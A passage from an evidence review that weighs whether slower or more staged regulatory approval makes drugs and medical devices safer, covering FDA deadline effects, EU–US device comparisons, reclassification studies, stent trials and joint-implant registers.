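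A later study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), is useful because its drugs overlap only partly with the disputed set. It followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved near the deadline had post-market safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs (95% range 1.2 to 3.1). *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs* (Brennan, 2017) lists the 123 events over a median follow-up of 11.7 years: 61 boxed warnings, 59 FDA safety communications and only three withdrawals.

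This makes it hard to dismiss the link as a product of Carpenter's data errors. But the link is probably weaker than his team first reported, and most of the events are warnings. The FDA's objection about confounding also applies to the later study.

### The December surge

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators approve more drugs just before informal deadlines, such as the end of a month or a holiday. It covers 3,312 approvals in the United States and 4,871 in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. If regulators spread their approvals evenly, 8.3% would fall in December. The actual share was 15% in the United States and 21% elsewhere. Approvals also rose by about half in the last 10 days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New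 Year only in the Asian countries.

None of the agencies that Cohen and colleagues studied had a formal quota for the calendar year. The FDA counts its approvals by a financial year that ends in September, so a rush to meet a yearly total should come in September. The researchers think regulators like to finish pending work before a break.

They describe the rush with a small model. A regulator can approve a drug now, reject it, or wait one period at a cost of d and learn for certain whether it is safe. The regulator gains R from any approval and loses a larger amount, C, if the drug proves unsafe. If p is the chance that the drug is safe, approving it now is worth R − (1 − p)C on average, while waiting is worth pR − d. Approving now is therefore better than waiting when:

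1 − p < d / (C − R)

Suppose that C − R is 10. If the regulator loses 0.5 by waiting, it will approve at once any drug with less than a 5% chance of being unsafe. If it loses 1 by waiting just before Christmas, the limit rises to 10%. The regulator then approves more drugs at once, and those drugs are less safe on average. This result depends on the assumption that a short wait reveals whether a drug is safe. That is the point in dispute, so it has to be tested with evidence on actual drugs.

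Cohen and colleagues compared side-effect reports for drugs that treat the same disease and were approved in the same year. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than the others, in both the United States and Europe. Drugs approved late in a month also had more. In years when an unusually large share of approvals came in December, the drugs approved that month had even more reports.

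Drugs approved in December had not spent unusually long under review, and they were no more novel than others in their chemistry or in how they worked, which suggests that agencies were not saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. Cohen and colleagues tested whether companies might instead have timed their weakest drugs to come up for decision in December. They calculated when each American application was due by adding six or 10 months to its submission date. Drugs that were merely due in December had no more reports than others.

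That last test is the closest the study comes to random assignment, but it supports the theory less than it first seems to. Drugs due in December should be more likely to be approved in December. If a December approval were dangerous in itself, drugs due that month should have at least slightly more reports. The study instead estimates slightly fewer, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle the question. With full adjustment, the 95% range runs from 41% fewer reports to 31% more.

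The evidence has other weaknesses. The 20% excess in the United States is statistically significant only at the 10% level when drugs are compared within the same disease and year. Adjusting for the number of prescriptions makes the December excess larger, at about 41%, and clearer, but it also produces implausible results. American drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving had more than three times as many reported deaths as others. Those approved in the week before Lunar New Year had 67% more, even though American regulators have no holiday then and approve no extra drugs. Cohen and colleagues had used Lunar New Year as a check, expecting no effect in the United States. A few heavily reported drugs that happened to be approved in those weeks could explain both results, and the same problem could also have affected the December figure.

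#### How many deaths?

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cost between 1,400 and 9,000 lives a year. The lower figure comes from a short calculation:

77 December drugs × 1,200 reports each × 20% extra × 7.6% of reports that are deaths ≈ 1,400

The lower figure is cautious. It is based on the assumption that every December drug would still have won approval after a more careful review, but with a better label or dose and an average number of side effects. It also includes only reports in which the drug was the main suspect. The higher figure is based on less cautious choices.

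The calculation counts every reported death as one the drug caused. But a doctor who files a report only suspects the drug, and many patients who die while taking a medicine were already very ill. Many deaths that drugs do cause also go unreported, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

The 20% is also uncertain. The range for the American estimate is zero to about 51%, which by the same calculation gives between zero and 3,600 deaths. The total depends directly on the number of drugs, too. The calculation uses 77, but the approval counts in the rest of the paper imply about 44 December approvals a year, including those in Asia. Using 44 would reduce the total to about 800 deaths. The 77 may come from a busier span of years.

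The average is 1,200 reports per drug, but drugs differ greatly. When Cohen and colleagues counted reports directly instead of in percentage terms, a drug approved in the US in December had 2,642 extra reports, 11 times the 240 used in the calculation. A few widely used drugs can apparently change the answer by a factor of 10. The 1,400 figure is best read as an illustration of what a 20% excess could mean if the excess is real and the reports are a fair guide to deaths. It also leaves out any patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the rush does more harm than good overall, since regulators might be too cautious the rest of the year.

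### Short reviews and thin evidence

A drug can also reach the market faster because the company tested it less before applying. The FDA's priority review shortens the deadline for a decision without changing the evidence required, whereas accelerated approval, which let Aduhelm onto the market, requires less evidence. Researchers who group the FDA's expedited programs together cannot tell whether hurried reviewers or thin evidence caused a problem.

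*Safety related label changes for new drugs after approval in the US* (Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim, 2017) paired 96 expedited drugs with 96 standard ones. The expedited drugs had 38% more safety-related label changes, according to *Expedited Approval Pathways Associated With Increased Safety-Related Label Changes* (Brennan, 2017). *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals* (Doshi, 2017) reports that the rate was somewhere between 7% and 106% higher for the two most important kinds of change, boxed warnings and statements about who must not take the drug. Detection bias may explain some of the difference.

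The 2017 study by Downing and colleagues better separates accelerated approval from short reviews. Drugs with accelerated approval had later safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had them at less than half the rate of others. This lower rate may be partly because drugs with strong evidence and few side effects are easy to approve quickly, but it is still evidence against the idea that every month taken off a review adds risk.

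Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs*, a trade press summary, describes a similar pattern. Accelerated approval was associated with more safety changes after launch, but the other expedited programs were not. Drugs tested on fewer people before approval generally had no more safety events afterwards than drugs tested on more people. This is surprising because, by the 3/n rule, a smaller trial can miss larger risks.

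One explanation is that drugs with small trials often treat rare diseases. If only a few thousand patients ever take a drug, a rare side effect may never show up, so the FDA won't warn about it. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found that the first safety action took about eight times as long for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, as for other drugs. Having few patients would produce that delay even if the drugs were no safer, so a lack of safety actions is weak evidence that a drug approved after a small trial is safe.

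*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers all 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025 the FDA had taken some safety action on 36 of them, or 69%. That figure isn't comparable to the 32% of drugs with a safety event in Downing's study, because Mooghali and colleagues counted any new entry in the warnings section of a label. Of the 36 drugs, 33 had such an entry. Only six drugs got a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

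The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs approved in the ordinary way, so it cannot show whether accelerated approval made the drugs' safety record worse. Some of its details suggest that the number of warnings depends heavily on how much doctors use and study a drug. Of the 33 drugs that later earned full approval, 26 received new warnings, compared with three of the 11 that left the market. The FDA had ordered follow-up trials with safety analyses for 13 drugs, and 12 of them had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39.

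Public Citizen criticizes the one- to two-month reviews under the FDA's priority voucher program, which are much shorter than the reviews most of these studies covered. Olson's estimate comes mainly from a period in which average reviews fell from 31 months to under 17, so it can't safely be extended to two-month reviews. Downing's good results for reviews under 200 days include many that took about six months, three times the voucher program's longest target. Safety problems also take time to appear. In Mooghali's study the first action came a median of 2.2 years after approval, so a clean record by the end of 2026 would be weak evidence that the voucher reviews are safe. When enough time has passed, the fairest comparison will be with drugs that had equally large trials and a normal review.

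### Would longer reviews help?

The deadline and December studies show, at most, that reviewers make worse decisions when they hurry to finish. Carpenter and colleagues compared decisions made just before a deadline with decisions made at other times, including much earlier ones. Cohen and colleagues compared decisions made in December with those made during the rest of the year. Neither study shows that the FDA should take longer over every review. Giving reviewers more time would not necessarily improve their decisions, and many might still hurry to finish just before the later deadline.

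Doernberg and colleagues found that, among 260 drugs approved after October 2013, those reviewed for more than 400 days had their first safety action in about a sixth of the time it took for the rest. The most likely reason is that reviewers spend longer on drugs that worry them, so this isn't evidence that long reviews cause harm. But it does mean that a long review doesn't guarantee a safe drug, since the extra months weren't enough to cancel out the risks that made reviewers hesitate.

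Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, tested whether anything easy to count in the FDA's review files predicted later safety problems. Priority status and a boxed warning at approval did, but other information generally did not. They concluded that reviewers might not be able to prevent the later problems with the data they have. The team again included Nardinelli, who as an FDA economist has some interest in that conclusion. An experienced reviewer may also notice a pattern in patients' records that simple counts would miss. Still, the conclusion agrees with the 3/n rule, since spending more months on the same files doesn't add patients to the data.

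Olson's study is still the best evidence that longer reviews in themselves lead to safer drugs, but Grabowski and Wang did not confirm its finding, so the claim is in doubt. In the slow reviews of the early 1990s, applications may have spent much of the time waiting for an overworked reviewer, and Olson's figures do not distinguish that wait from the time spent reading the file.

The evidence better supports removing the rush. Cohen and colleagues suggest capping an agency's monthly drug approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months. They also suggest holding drugs approved just before a year-end or a holiday and checking them again in early January. Patients would wait a few more weeks for those drugs, and all other reviews would take as long as they do now.

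## Are medical devices safer where approval takes longer?

The United States sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review before sale. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, through a process called 510(k). Bench tests and perhaps a small clinical study are normally enough. Class III devices, such as pacemakers and coronary stents, sustain life or could do serious harm. New ones generally need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. Europe has historically been faster. Under a 1993 directive, a company could choose among more than 70 private firms, called notified bodies, to certify that its device was safe and performed as intended. The company did not have to prove that the device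 was effective.

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) attributes the differences between the two systems mostly to history. Congress passed the American law in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had injured several thousand women. European governments wrote theirs after a long and frustrating effort to harmonize their food and drug rules, and they wanted to avoid more bureaucracy. Since neither history has much to do with how risky a particular device is, the difference between the two regions is close to a natural experiment. However, companies still choose where to apply first, which weakens the comparison.

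### More recalls for devices that Europe approved first

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopedic and neurological devices that Europe approved between 2005 and 2010. The United States also approved 206 of them, 63% of them after Europe had. By January 2016, 27% of the devices approved first in Europe had had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjusting for time, type of device, regulatory route and company size, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the rate for Europe-first devices was 2.9 times the rate for the others (95% range 1.4 to 6.2). Cardiac Rhythm News' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA* reports a ratio of 4.6 for recalls alone.

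A writer at the trade magazine 24x7 asked why a device that eventually passed American review should do worse because Europe had approved it earlier. Thin evidence is the obvious explanation for some of the devices. Where the United States required a full premarket approval, it was typically 36 months behind Europe, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. But 40% of the devices approved in both places took the 510(k) route, where the lag was one month, which is too short to learn much about an implant. Orthopedic devices were even approved faster in the United States than in Europe, according to OrthoBuzz (2016). For many devices in the study, then, earlier European approval is a poor indicator of how much testing they had undergone.

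Hwang and colleagues suspect that companies launched devices in Europe at an earlier stage of development, when the designs still had faults to fix. If so, those faults would have harmed whichever patients got the devices first. The American delay would have protected Americans partly by displacing harm to Europeans, who would have been using the devices when the problems were found. Similarly, drugs sold abroad for longer before their American launch had fewer reports of serious harm. The device study counts devices with alerts rather than injured patients on each side of the Atlantic, so it can't show how much harm the delay displaced and how much it prevented.

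Longer observation is a less likely explanation, because the statistical method compares devices after equal follow-up. Selection is a bigger concern, because the study included only devices approved in Europe. It would have left out a device that launched first in America and failed there before its maker applied in Europe, while it included 103 devices that never won American approval. The analysis adjusts separately for those 103, but no adjustment can account for any American failures that were left out.

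The numbers are also small. Only 11 of the 77 America-first devices had an alert or recall, and five more would have raised their rate from 14% to 21%. The count also depends on reporting habits. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, describes British records in which manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. That rise is too large to be explained by more dangerous devices alone. Poor European records may also have hidden some recalls, which would make the true gap wider than the measured one.

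Earlier comparisons of Europe and the United States are weaker evidence than Hwang's result. Grennan and Town mention reports by the Boston Consulting Group that found no difference in recalls between the two regions, and a reply from the FDA listing 12 devices that Europe had approved and the United States had not. Four of the 12 had seriously harmed patients, and the FDA thought the other eight would have failed its test of effectiveness. Because the FDA chose the 12 devices itself, they can't be used to estimate how often devices approved in Europe cause harm. Hwang's result makes it plausible that devices launched early in Europe were riskier, but it doesn't show whether waiting three more years would have lowered that risk if nobody else had used the devices in the meantime.

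### How much extra testing is worth the wait?

Grennan and Town try to answer this question for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. They used monthly records of prices and purchases from 372 American and 416 European hospitals between 2004 and 2013. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States 10 months later than in Europe, or 17 months later for the more advanced kind that releases a drug.

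Stents went through larger trials during the longer wait for American approval. Among stents with published trials, makers had typically tested a stent on 1,313 patients by the time it entered the American market, compared with 280 when it entered the European market. By the 3/n rule, a harm that never appeared in the trials could still affect up to about 1 in 440 patients after testing on 1,313, compared with 1 in 90 after testing on 280. Most trials in both regions followed each patient for a year, so the extra months went mainly on recruiting more people.

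Grennan and Town looked at European hospitals to find out whether doctors valued trial results. Some stents on sale there were in American trials at the time and others were not. Use of the stents in trials grew and became steadier over time, as you would expect if doctors were learning from the results and disliked uncertainty. Use of the other stents neither grew nor became steadier. Uncertainty about the two groups had been about the same at the start, so the difference probably came from the trials. Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors were sensibly waiting for the American results before implanting a new device.

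Hundreds of hospitals used these stents for years, but European doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use, probably because nobody was systematically linking each stent to the patient's outcome. Gans argues that people learn about a technology by using it. This case suggests that such learning depends on keeping records.

In the model, doctors' uncertainty about a stent's quality shrinks as the trials go on:

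1 / (uncertainty after T extra months)² = 1 / (uncertainty at European approval)² + 1.6 × T

Grennan and Town measure uncertainty about a stent's quality on a scale based on how strongly doctors prefer one stent to another. Without any testing, uncertainty would be 0.31. European testing lowers it to 0.19. Six months of further trials lower it to 0.16, 12 months to 0.14 and 30 months to 0.11, so the early months reduce uncertainty the most. They weigh this gain against the loss to patients who wait for a better stent and the cost of trials, $1.6 million a month, which leads some makers to give up.

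In the model, total benefit to patients and companies is highest when trials run 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, at 4–6% above the level with European testing alone. The margin of error is up to eight months either way, and the actual American lag falls within or close to that range. Europe has less to gain from longer trials because its doctors can already use the results of the trials that American patients wait for. When the model accounts for this, the best extra testing time for Europe falls to between 6 and 13 months, and the gain to 1–3%. If the United States dropped its additional trials, Europe's total benefit would fall by 6.4%.

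The estimate covers the value of knowing how well a stent works, but not the value of basic safety checks, because both regions required similar ones. Safety and performance are hard to separate for stents, since a stent that works badly leaves the patient needing another procedure, and doctors' preferences matched the rates of repeat procedures in trials. The 16-month figure shouldn't be applied to other products. If new stents had varied half as much in quality, at most a month of extra testing would have maximized the total benefit. If trials had cost five times as much and makers had dropped out as a result, the best amount would have been zero.

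#### Europe's tougher law

The European Union tightened its device law in April 2017, requiring more data on high-risk devices before and after launch. Hwang's devices and the stents all date from the older system, but Grennan and Town's model gives a rough idea of what to expect under the new one. With three more months of trials, between 46 and 78 new stents would reach Europe over ten years, depending on how many makers gave up. With 12 more months, the range is 32 to 76. A tougher law could therefore keep a lot of products off the market, although the weaker ones would tend to go first.

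Comparing recall counts before and after 2017 would be a poor test of whether the law made patients safer, because the counts also depend on how well faults are detected. It is better to watch whether trial results are published, since trials help doctors only if they can read the results. Hwang's study included 75 devices that counted as major innovations, and results from the main trials had been published for 49% of them. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* describes an email in which a notified body declined to share clinical data because its client, the manufacturer, considered them commercially sensitive.

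### What happened when the FDA eased its rules

The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class, which allows a comparison within one country. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studies 12 types moved from Class III to Class II, including soft contact lenses for daily wear and spinal fusion implants, and 56 simpler types moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998. Rogers cites a survey, mostly of young companies, that put the average cost of meeting FDA requirements at $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device, so a move from Class III to Class II saves a company a lot of money.

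Rogers measures how each device type changed after the move and subtracts the change in similar types that had not moved. Rogers prefers to compare each type with the two whose records were most similar over the previous five years. A second comparison uses devices for similar conditions, such as extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in Class III when daily-wear lenses moved. A third uses types for which the FDA eased the rules only after the study period, because it must have considered them nearly as suitable. Before the moves, the groups followed similar trends. The timing of the moves was also fairly arbitrary. For example, the FDA took almost ten years to announce the change for contact lenses, largely because the supporting evidence was in companies' confidential files.

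The moves to Class II increased patents and new device submissions by roughly 140% to 315%, and many of the companies behind them were new to the field. The moves to Class I affected patents less, but the prices of procedures that used the devices fell by around 30%.

#### Did more people get hurt?

For the 12 device types that moved to Class II, the statement in Rogers' abstract that severe adverse events did not increase is too reassuring. In the preferred comparison, reports of hospitalization rose by about three a year per device type, from a base of one every four years, a statistically significant increase. The other two comparisons give nearly the same number with wider margins of error, and the increase is significant in all three under an alternative estimation method. Reported deaths probably rose too, though less clearly. Reports of life-threatening events went up or down depending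 on the comparison.

These figures are counts, and the number of patients using the devices must have changed. One of Rogers' alternative models implies that hospitalization reports roughly quadrupled. Submissions of new devices also roughly quadrupled. If use had grown at the same pace, the accident rate would have stayed about the same. But submissions don't measure how many patients used the devices, and Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to insurance records of procedures, too few to calculate a rate. Harm may have increased, but nobody knows whether the risk per patient did.

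For the 56 device types that moved to Class I, Rogers estimates that hospitalizations fell by 61–71% compared with what would otherwise have happened. Fiedler, a health policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, questions this estimate in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a set of slides on an earlier draft. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many of these types changed class. Before the change, an average type had 0.14 reported hospitalizations a year, yet the estimated drop is 1.77 a year, more than 12 times the starting level. Reports can't fall below zero, so they must have risen in the comparison group. Fiedler doubts that similar trends under the old reporting rules prove that the groups would have stayed similar under the new ones. Fiedler also called the safety results for the moves to Class II "mixed signs, somewhat noisy".

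Rogers accepts that the reporting change probably inflated the early drop, but offers several checks. Serious reports from hospitals and other sources, which had no sudden change in 1996, also fell. Serious events per procedure fell too, for the 15 device types with usable insurance records. Starting about seven years after the move, the eased types had around half as many recalls as the comparison group. These checks make it unlikely that ending review for such simple devices caused much harm, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

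#### Lawsuits and the age of a device

Rogers argues that devices became safer after the FDA stopped reviewing them because their makers were more exposed to lawsuits. In the 1990s, a company could often use FDA clearance as a defense when an injured patient sued. The maker of a Class I device has no clearance to cite, so it has more reason to prevent injuries. This explanation fits the finding that large companies improved more than small ones, since a small company can escape a big judgment through bankruptcy. It also fits what happened in 2015, when the FDA moved more than 200 other device types to Class I and serious events did not change. Most of those types had already lost that legal protection.

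The timing casts doubt on this theory. The Supreme Court's 1996 ruling in *Medtronic v. Lohr* weakened the legal protection of Class II devices in general, so makers of devices that stayed in Class II also became easier to sue at about the time the first types moved. Whatever the role of lawsuits, the 2015 result suggests that the review had been preventing few serious injuries from these low-risk devices, since removing it made no visible difference.

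Rogers also finds that easing the rules early in a device's life was riskier. For 25 device types that moved from Class III to Class II, Rogers fitted a line relating each type's age at the move to the change in the share of its adverse event reports that were serious. The line implies that easing the rules for a ten-year-old type would raise that share by about 10 percentage points, and that the effect would fall to zero for a type about 30 years old. For moves from Class II to Class I, the effect would reach zero at 63 years.

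This makes sense because engineers and regulators need time to learn how a product fails and to write standards that address those failures. But 25 types is a small sample for a regression that also adjusts for five other factors, and the link with age is weaker when Rogers uses the number of serious events instead of their share. More than 80% of current Class III types are over 30 years old, which Rogers takes as a sign that many could move to a lower class. Fiedler doubts the results would apply to other Class III devices, because the FDA chose which types to move and they look very different from the rest. A pacemaker design may be well understood after 40 years, but a manufacturing defect can still kill a patient.

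### What strict review still misses

Many devices turn out to have faults even after premarket approval, the strict route. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 devices that received this approval from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 35% had had a serious recall, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026). About 10% had a Class I recall, the most serious kind (the term is unrelated to Class I devices).

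The typical recall came 2.6 years after approval, whereas the main trials had typically followed patients for only six to nine months. Longer trials might have caught some of these problems, but they would have kept every device from patients for years. Design or the selection of components accounted for 37% of recalls, and poor control of the manufacturing process for another 19%. Longer trials would have done little about manufacturing mistakes made after the trials ended.

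Most features of the devices and their trials did not predict recalls, but trial design did predict Class I recalls, the most serious kind. A third of the devices tested without a comparison group had a Class I recall, compared with 6% of those tested against a group of patients treated at the same time. Only 20 devices had such a recall, so these percentages are imprecise, and the riskiest devices may be the hardest to test against such a group. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that, among 903 FDA-authorized devices with AI functions, those with missing information about their clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Both results suggest that the quality of the evidence matters more than the time spent collecting it.

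Devices also change after approval. A maker can modify a Class III device by filing a supplement to the original approval, so a device can belong to the strictest class without a full new review. In Hwang's study, 37% of the devices approved in both the European Union and the United States had entered the US market through a supplement. Cardiovascular Business' *How the FDA's approval process puts the safety of heart patients at risk* reports that devices with such modifications are much more likely to be recalled.

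None of this shows that strict review is useless. Of 157 heart devices with Class I recalls between 2013 and 2022, 71% had come through the light route and 29% through the strict one, according to HealthDay (2024). These shares don't show which route is safer, because they don't account for how many devices came through each route or how many patients used them, and the strict route handles the most dangerous products.

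Mooghali and colleagues want hospitals to record a unique identifier for each device, so that researchers can trace problems to a particular model. In Grennan and Town's model, if doctors could learn as much from tracking devices in ordinary use as from trials, stents would need no testing before launch beyond what Europe already required, and the total benefit would be 15–18% higher than under the best policy that relies on trials alone. That figure assumes that tracking costs nothing and that everyday records are as informative as a randomized trial. The second assumption is doubtful, although everyday records would be better at revealing rare harms.

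## Does introducing joint implants in stages reduce failures?

Of all the products in this debate, joint implants come closest to a direct test of staged rollout. Hip and knee replacements are better documented than new stents were in Europe, because several countries keep a national register that links each artificial joint to any later revision, a repeat operation to replace or repair it. Researchers have also studied some designs very closely in a few dozen patients, so the registers can be used to compare those designs with others that weren't studied this way.

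Joint implants are also a hard case, because an implant can loosen from the bone so slowly that it takes ten years to fail, and a bad design can look fine at first. About 90% of hip and knee implants last ten years, according to *RSA and Registries* (Nelissen, Pijls and colleagues, 2011). The Capital hip went on sale in Britain in 1991 as a low-cost option, and within six years 95 centers had given it to almost 5,000 patients. Its failure rate at five years was 20%.

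### Measuring movement instead of waiting for failure

The precise measurements in Malchau's stepwise scheme come from an X-ray method called radiostereometric analysis (RSA). In his original 1995 version, he recommended using RSA in both the laboratory tests and the large clinical trials. Nelissen and colleagues, including Malchau, made RSA a separate step, a two-year study between the laboratory tests and the large trials. The Dutch Orthopaedic Association adopted a similar rule for new hips in 2011.

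For an RSA study, the surgeon usually places tiny metal beads in the bone around the implant. Two X-ray tubes then take pictures from different angles at the same time, and a computer calculates the implant's position relative to the beads. Repeating this over one or two years shows how far the implant has moved, to within 0.2 to 0.3 mm. Ordinary X-rays are 10 to 20 times less accurate.

Most implants settle a little. Pijls, Plevier and Nelissen (2018), in *RSA migration of total knee replacements*, combined 53 studies and found that the part fixed to the shinbone moves mostly in the first six months and then stays nearly still. Too much early movement suggests the implant is not firmly fixed to the bone. Nelissen and colleagues describe a study in which researchers followed 158 of these shinbone parts for up to ten years. Fifteen needed revision because they had loosened, and these had already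 moved significantly more than the rest at six months, when they were causing no symptoms.

By the 3/n rule, 40 patients without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 7.5%. RSA gets around this because every patient supplies a measurement, whereas a trial that counts failures learns little from each patient whose implant holds. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate sizes are:

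patients per group, counting failures ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients per group, measuring movement ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference in average movement)²

Suppose a good design fails in 5% of patients within ten years and a bad one fails in 10%. The first formula gives about 430 patients per group, all followed for ten years. Suppose the bad design also moves an average of 0.5 mm further in its first year, and movement varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.7 mm. The second formula then gives 31 patients per group, each followed for one year.

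Real studies have been about this small. Hips fixed with Boneloc, a bone cement of the early 1990s, loosened at up to 14 times the usual rate. A trial of 14 patients with Boneloc and 15 with a standard cement showed the problem within six months, but researchers started it only after the first failures had appeared. With the ProxiLock hip, six of 41 stems kept moving. Surgeons stopped using it and the manufacturer ended production, as should happen in a staged rollout.

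The largest check on the method is *Evaluation and refinement of thresholds for early migration of total knee replacements* (Puijk, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which matched 82 RSA studies with 157 long-term studies of the same knee designs to test limits set by a 2012 review. Under those limits, average movement in the first year was acceptable below about half a millimeter, unacceptable above 1.6 mm, and "at risk" in between. Among 415 new pairings of an RSA study with a long-term one, the limits misclassified two at five years and one at ten.

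The error rate below 1% overstates the method's accuracy because a design in the wide "at risk" band counts as correctly classified whether or not it later fails. The pairings also overlap, since the full set covers only 51 designs, and Puijk and colleagues had to estimate nearly half of the ten-year results from earlier ones. RSA can identify very stable and very unstable designs, but it is inconclusive for many in between.

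Puijk and colleagues also found that a design's average movement in the second year did not predict failure, probably because one or two loose implants barely change the average. *Tibial migration of a novel cementless total knee arthroplasty*, a 2026 study of a new knee implant, still cites low second-year movement as part of its evidence that the implant has bonded with the bone.

### The ASR hip

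DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, launched its ASR hip in Australia in 2003 without having to take any such steps. Australia did not require clinical evidence specific to a new hip (Graves, 2011, *What is happening with hip replacement?*). One version capped the worn head of the thighbone ("resurfacing"), and another, added in 2004, replaced the whole joint. In both, metal rubbed against metal.

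The Australian register published concerns about the resurfacing version of the ASR in 2006. A year later it reported that the device's revision rate was more than twice that of other resurfacing hips. DePuy withdrew the ASR from Australia in December 2009 and from the rest of the world in August 2010. By then, about 93,000 patients had one. Graves credits the register with reducing Australian use well before the recall. In *Out of joint*, the medical journalist Deborah Cohen (2011) investigated why the recall took so long and criticized companies' power to decide the fate of their own devices.

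DePuy's recall statement, quoted in MedCity News (2010), gave five-year revision rates in England and Wales of about 12% for the resurfacing version of the ASR and 13% for the total hip. Later figures were worse. The BMJ reported that 29% of patients given the total hip had had it replaced within six years. The National Joint Registry's *Outcomes after joint replacement 2003 to 2015* put the ten-year rate at 27% for the resurfacing version, compared with 2–3% for the most widely used conventional hips. Resurfacing hips generally do worse than conventional ones, but that explains only part of the gap. The registry's *Outcomes after joint replacement 2003 to 2013* put the ten-year rate at 30% for the ASR and 9% for a rival resurfacing hip, the Birmingham.

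Close monitoring may have raised some of these numbers. In *Ten-year outcomes following a cohort of ASR XL total hip arthroplasties*, 55% of 122 total hips needed a revision within about 11 years. Doctors checked those patients every year with scans and blood tests, and probably found damage they would have missed in someone with an ordinary hip implant. Monitoring can't explain the whole problem, since the register had shown the ASR's high revision rate years before the recall.

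An RSA study would probably not have revealed the ASR's defect, though people often cite the ASR as an argument for RSA. Penny, Ding and colleagues (2012), in *Early micromovement of the Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) femoral component*, measured 19 of the thighbone caps for two years and found them stable. The ASR's metal surfaces wore down instead, shedding particles that inflamed and damaged the tissue around the joint.

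The larger trials in Malchau's scheme would have had a better chance of detecting the ASR's high failure rate. By DePuy's figures, 500 ASR patients would have had 60 or more revisions within five years. Graves reports that 95% of hip patients in Australia still have a working joint after ten years, so 500 ordinary hips would have had about 25 revisions over ten years. Patients kept waiting for the ASR would have lost little, because surgeons already had good hips to offer them. The ASR is therefore close to an ideal case for slow deployment in terms of total harm.

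### Three comparisons of tested and untested knees

Nelissen and colleagues compared knee implant designs in the registers of Sweden, Australia and New Zealand. Designs that had been studied with radiostereometric analysis (RSA), which measures how much an implant moves in the bone, had 22% to 35% fewer revisions at five years than designs that had not. The researchers suggest that surgeons drop designs that move too much, so the tested designs still in use are the better ones.

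*TKA implants on average have lower mean 10-year revision rates* (Hasan, Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to seven registers and ten years. Across 103 RSA-tested and 236 untested designs, the tested ones again had lower revision rates, by about 20%. Hasan and colleagues point out that manufacturers that use RSA may simply test more thoroughly in general, or that cautious surgeons may prefer tested designs. They used published averages for each design, so they couldn't check whether the patients were similar.

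In February 2026 the same research group at Leiden, with some new members, published *The long-term revision risk of RSA-tested and non-RSA-tested TKA implants* (Van der Lelij, Pijls and colleagues, 2026). The study used individual records of 187,743 knee operations in the Netherlands from 2007 to 2016. The group expected tested implants to last longer. At five years the tested implants had a slightly lower revision rate than the untested ones, but at ten years their rate was higher.

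| Comparison | RSA-tested | Not RSA-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues: any revision, 5 years | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Hasan and colleagues: any revision, 10 years | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Van der Lelij and colleagues: major revision, 5 years | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Van der Lelij and colleagues: major revision, 10 years | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Van der Lelij and colleagues: major revision for loosening, 5 years | 1.0% | 1.0% |
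| Van der Lelij and colleagues: major revision for loosening, 10 years | 1.8% | 1.4% |

After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis and general health, the tested knees had a 14% lower revision rate than untested knees in the first two years. Their rate was 14% higher between two and seven years, and double between seven and ten years. The overall gap at ten years was only three revisions per 1,000 patients. Awkwardly for supporters of RSA, the tested knees did worse on loosening, the one kind of failure that RSA should predict.

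#### Why the result reversed

One implant, the cemented Optetrak, accounted for much of the harm. Ten-year revision rates among the tested knee implants ranged from 1.8% to 9.1%, and the Optetrak's was the highest. Its RSA study, published in 2004, gave no clear warning. Researchers first proposed limits for acceptable movement in 2012, and under those limits the Optetrak would have been "at risk".

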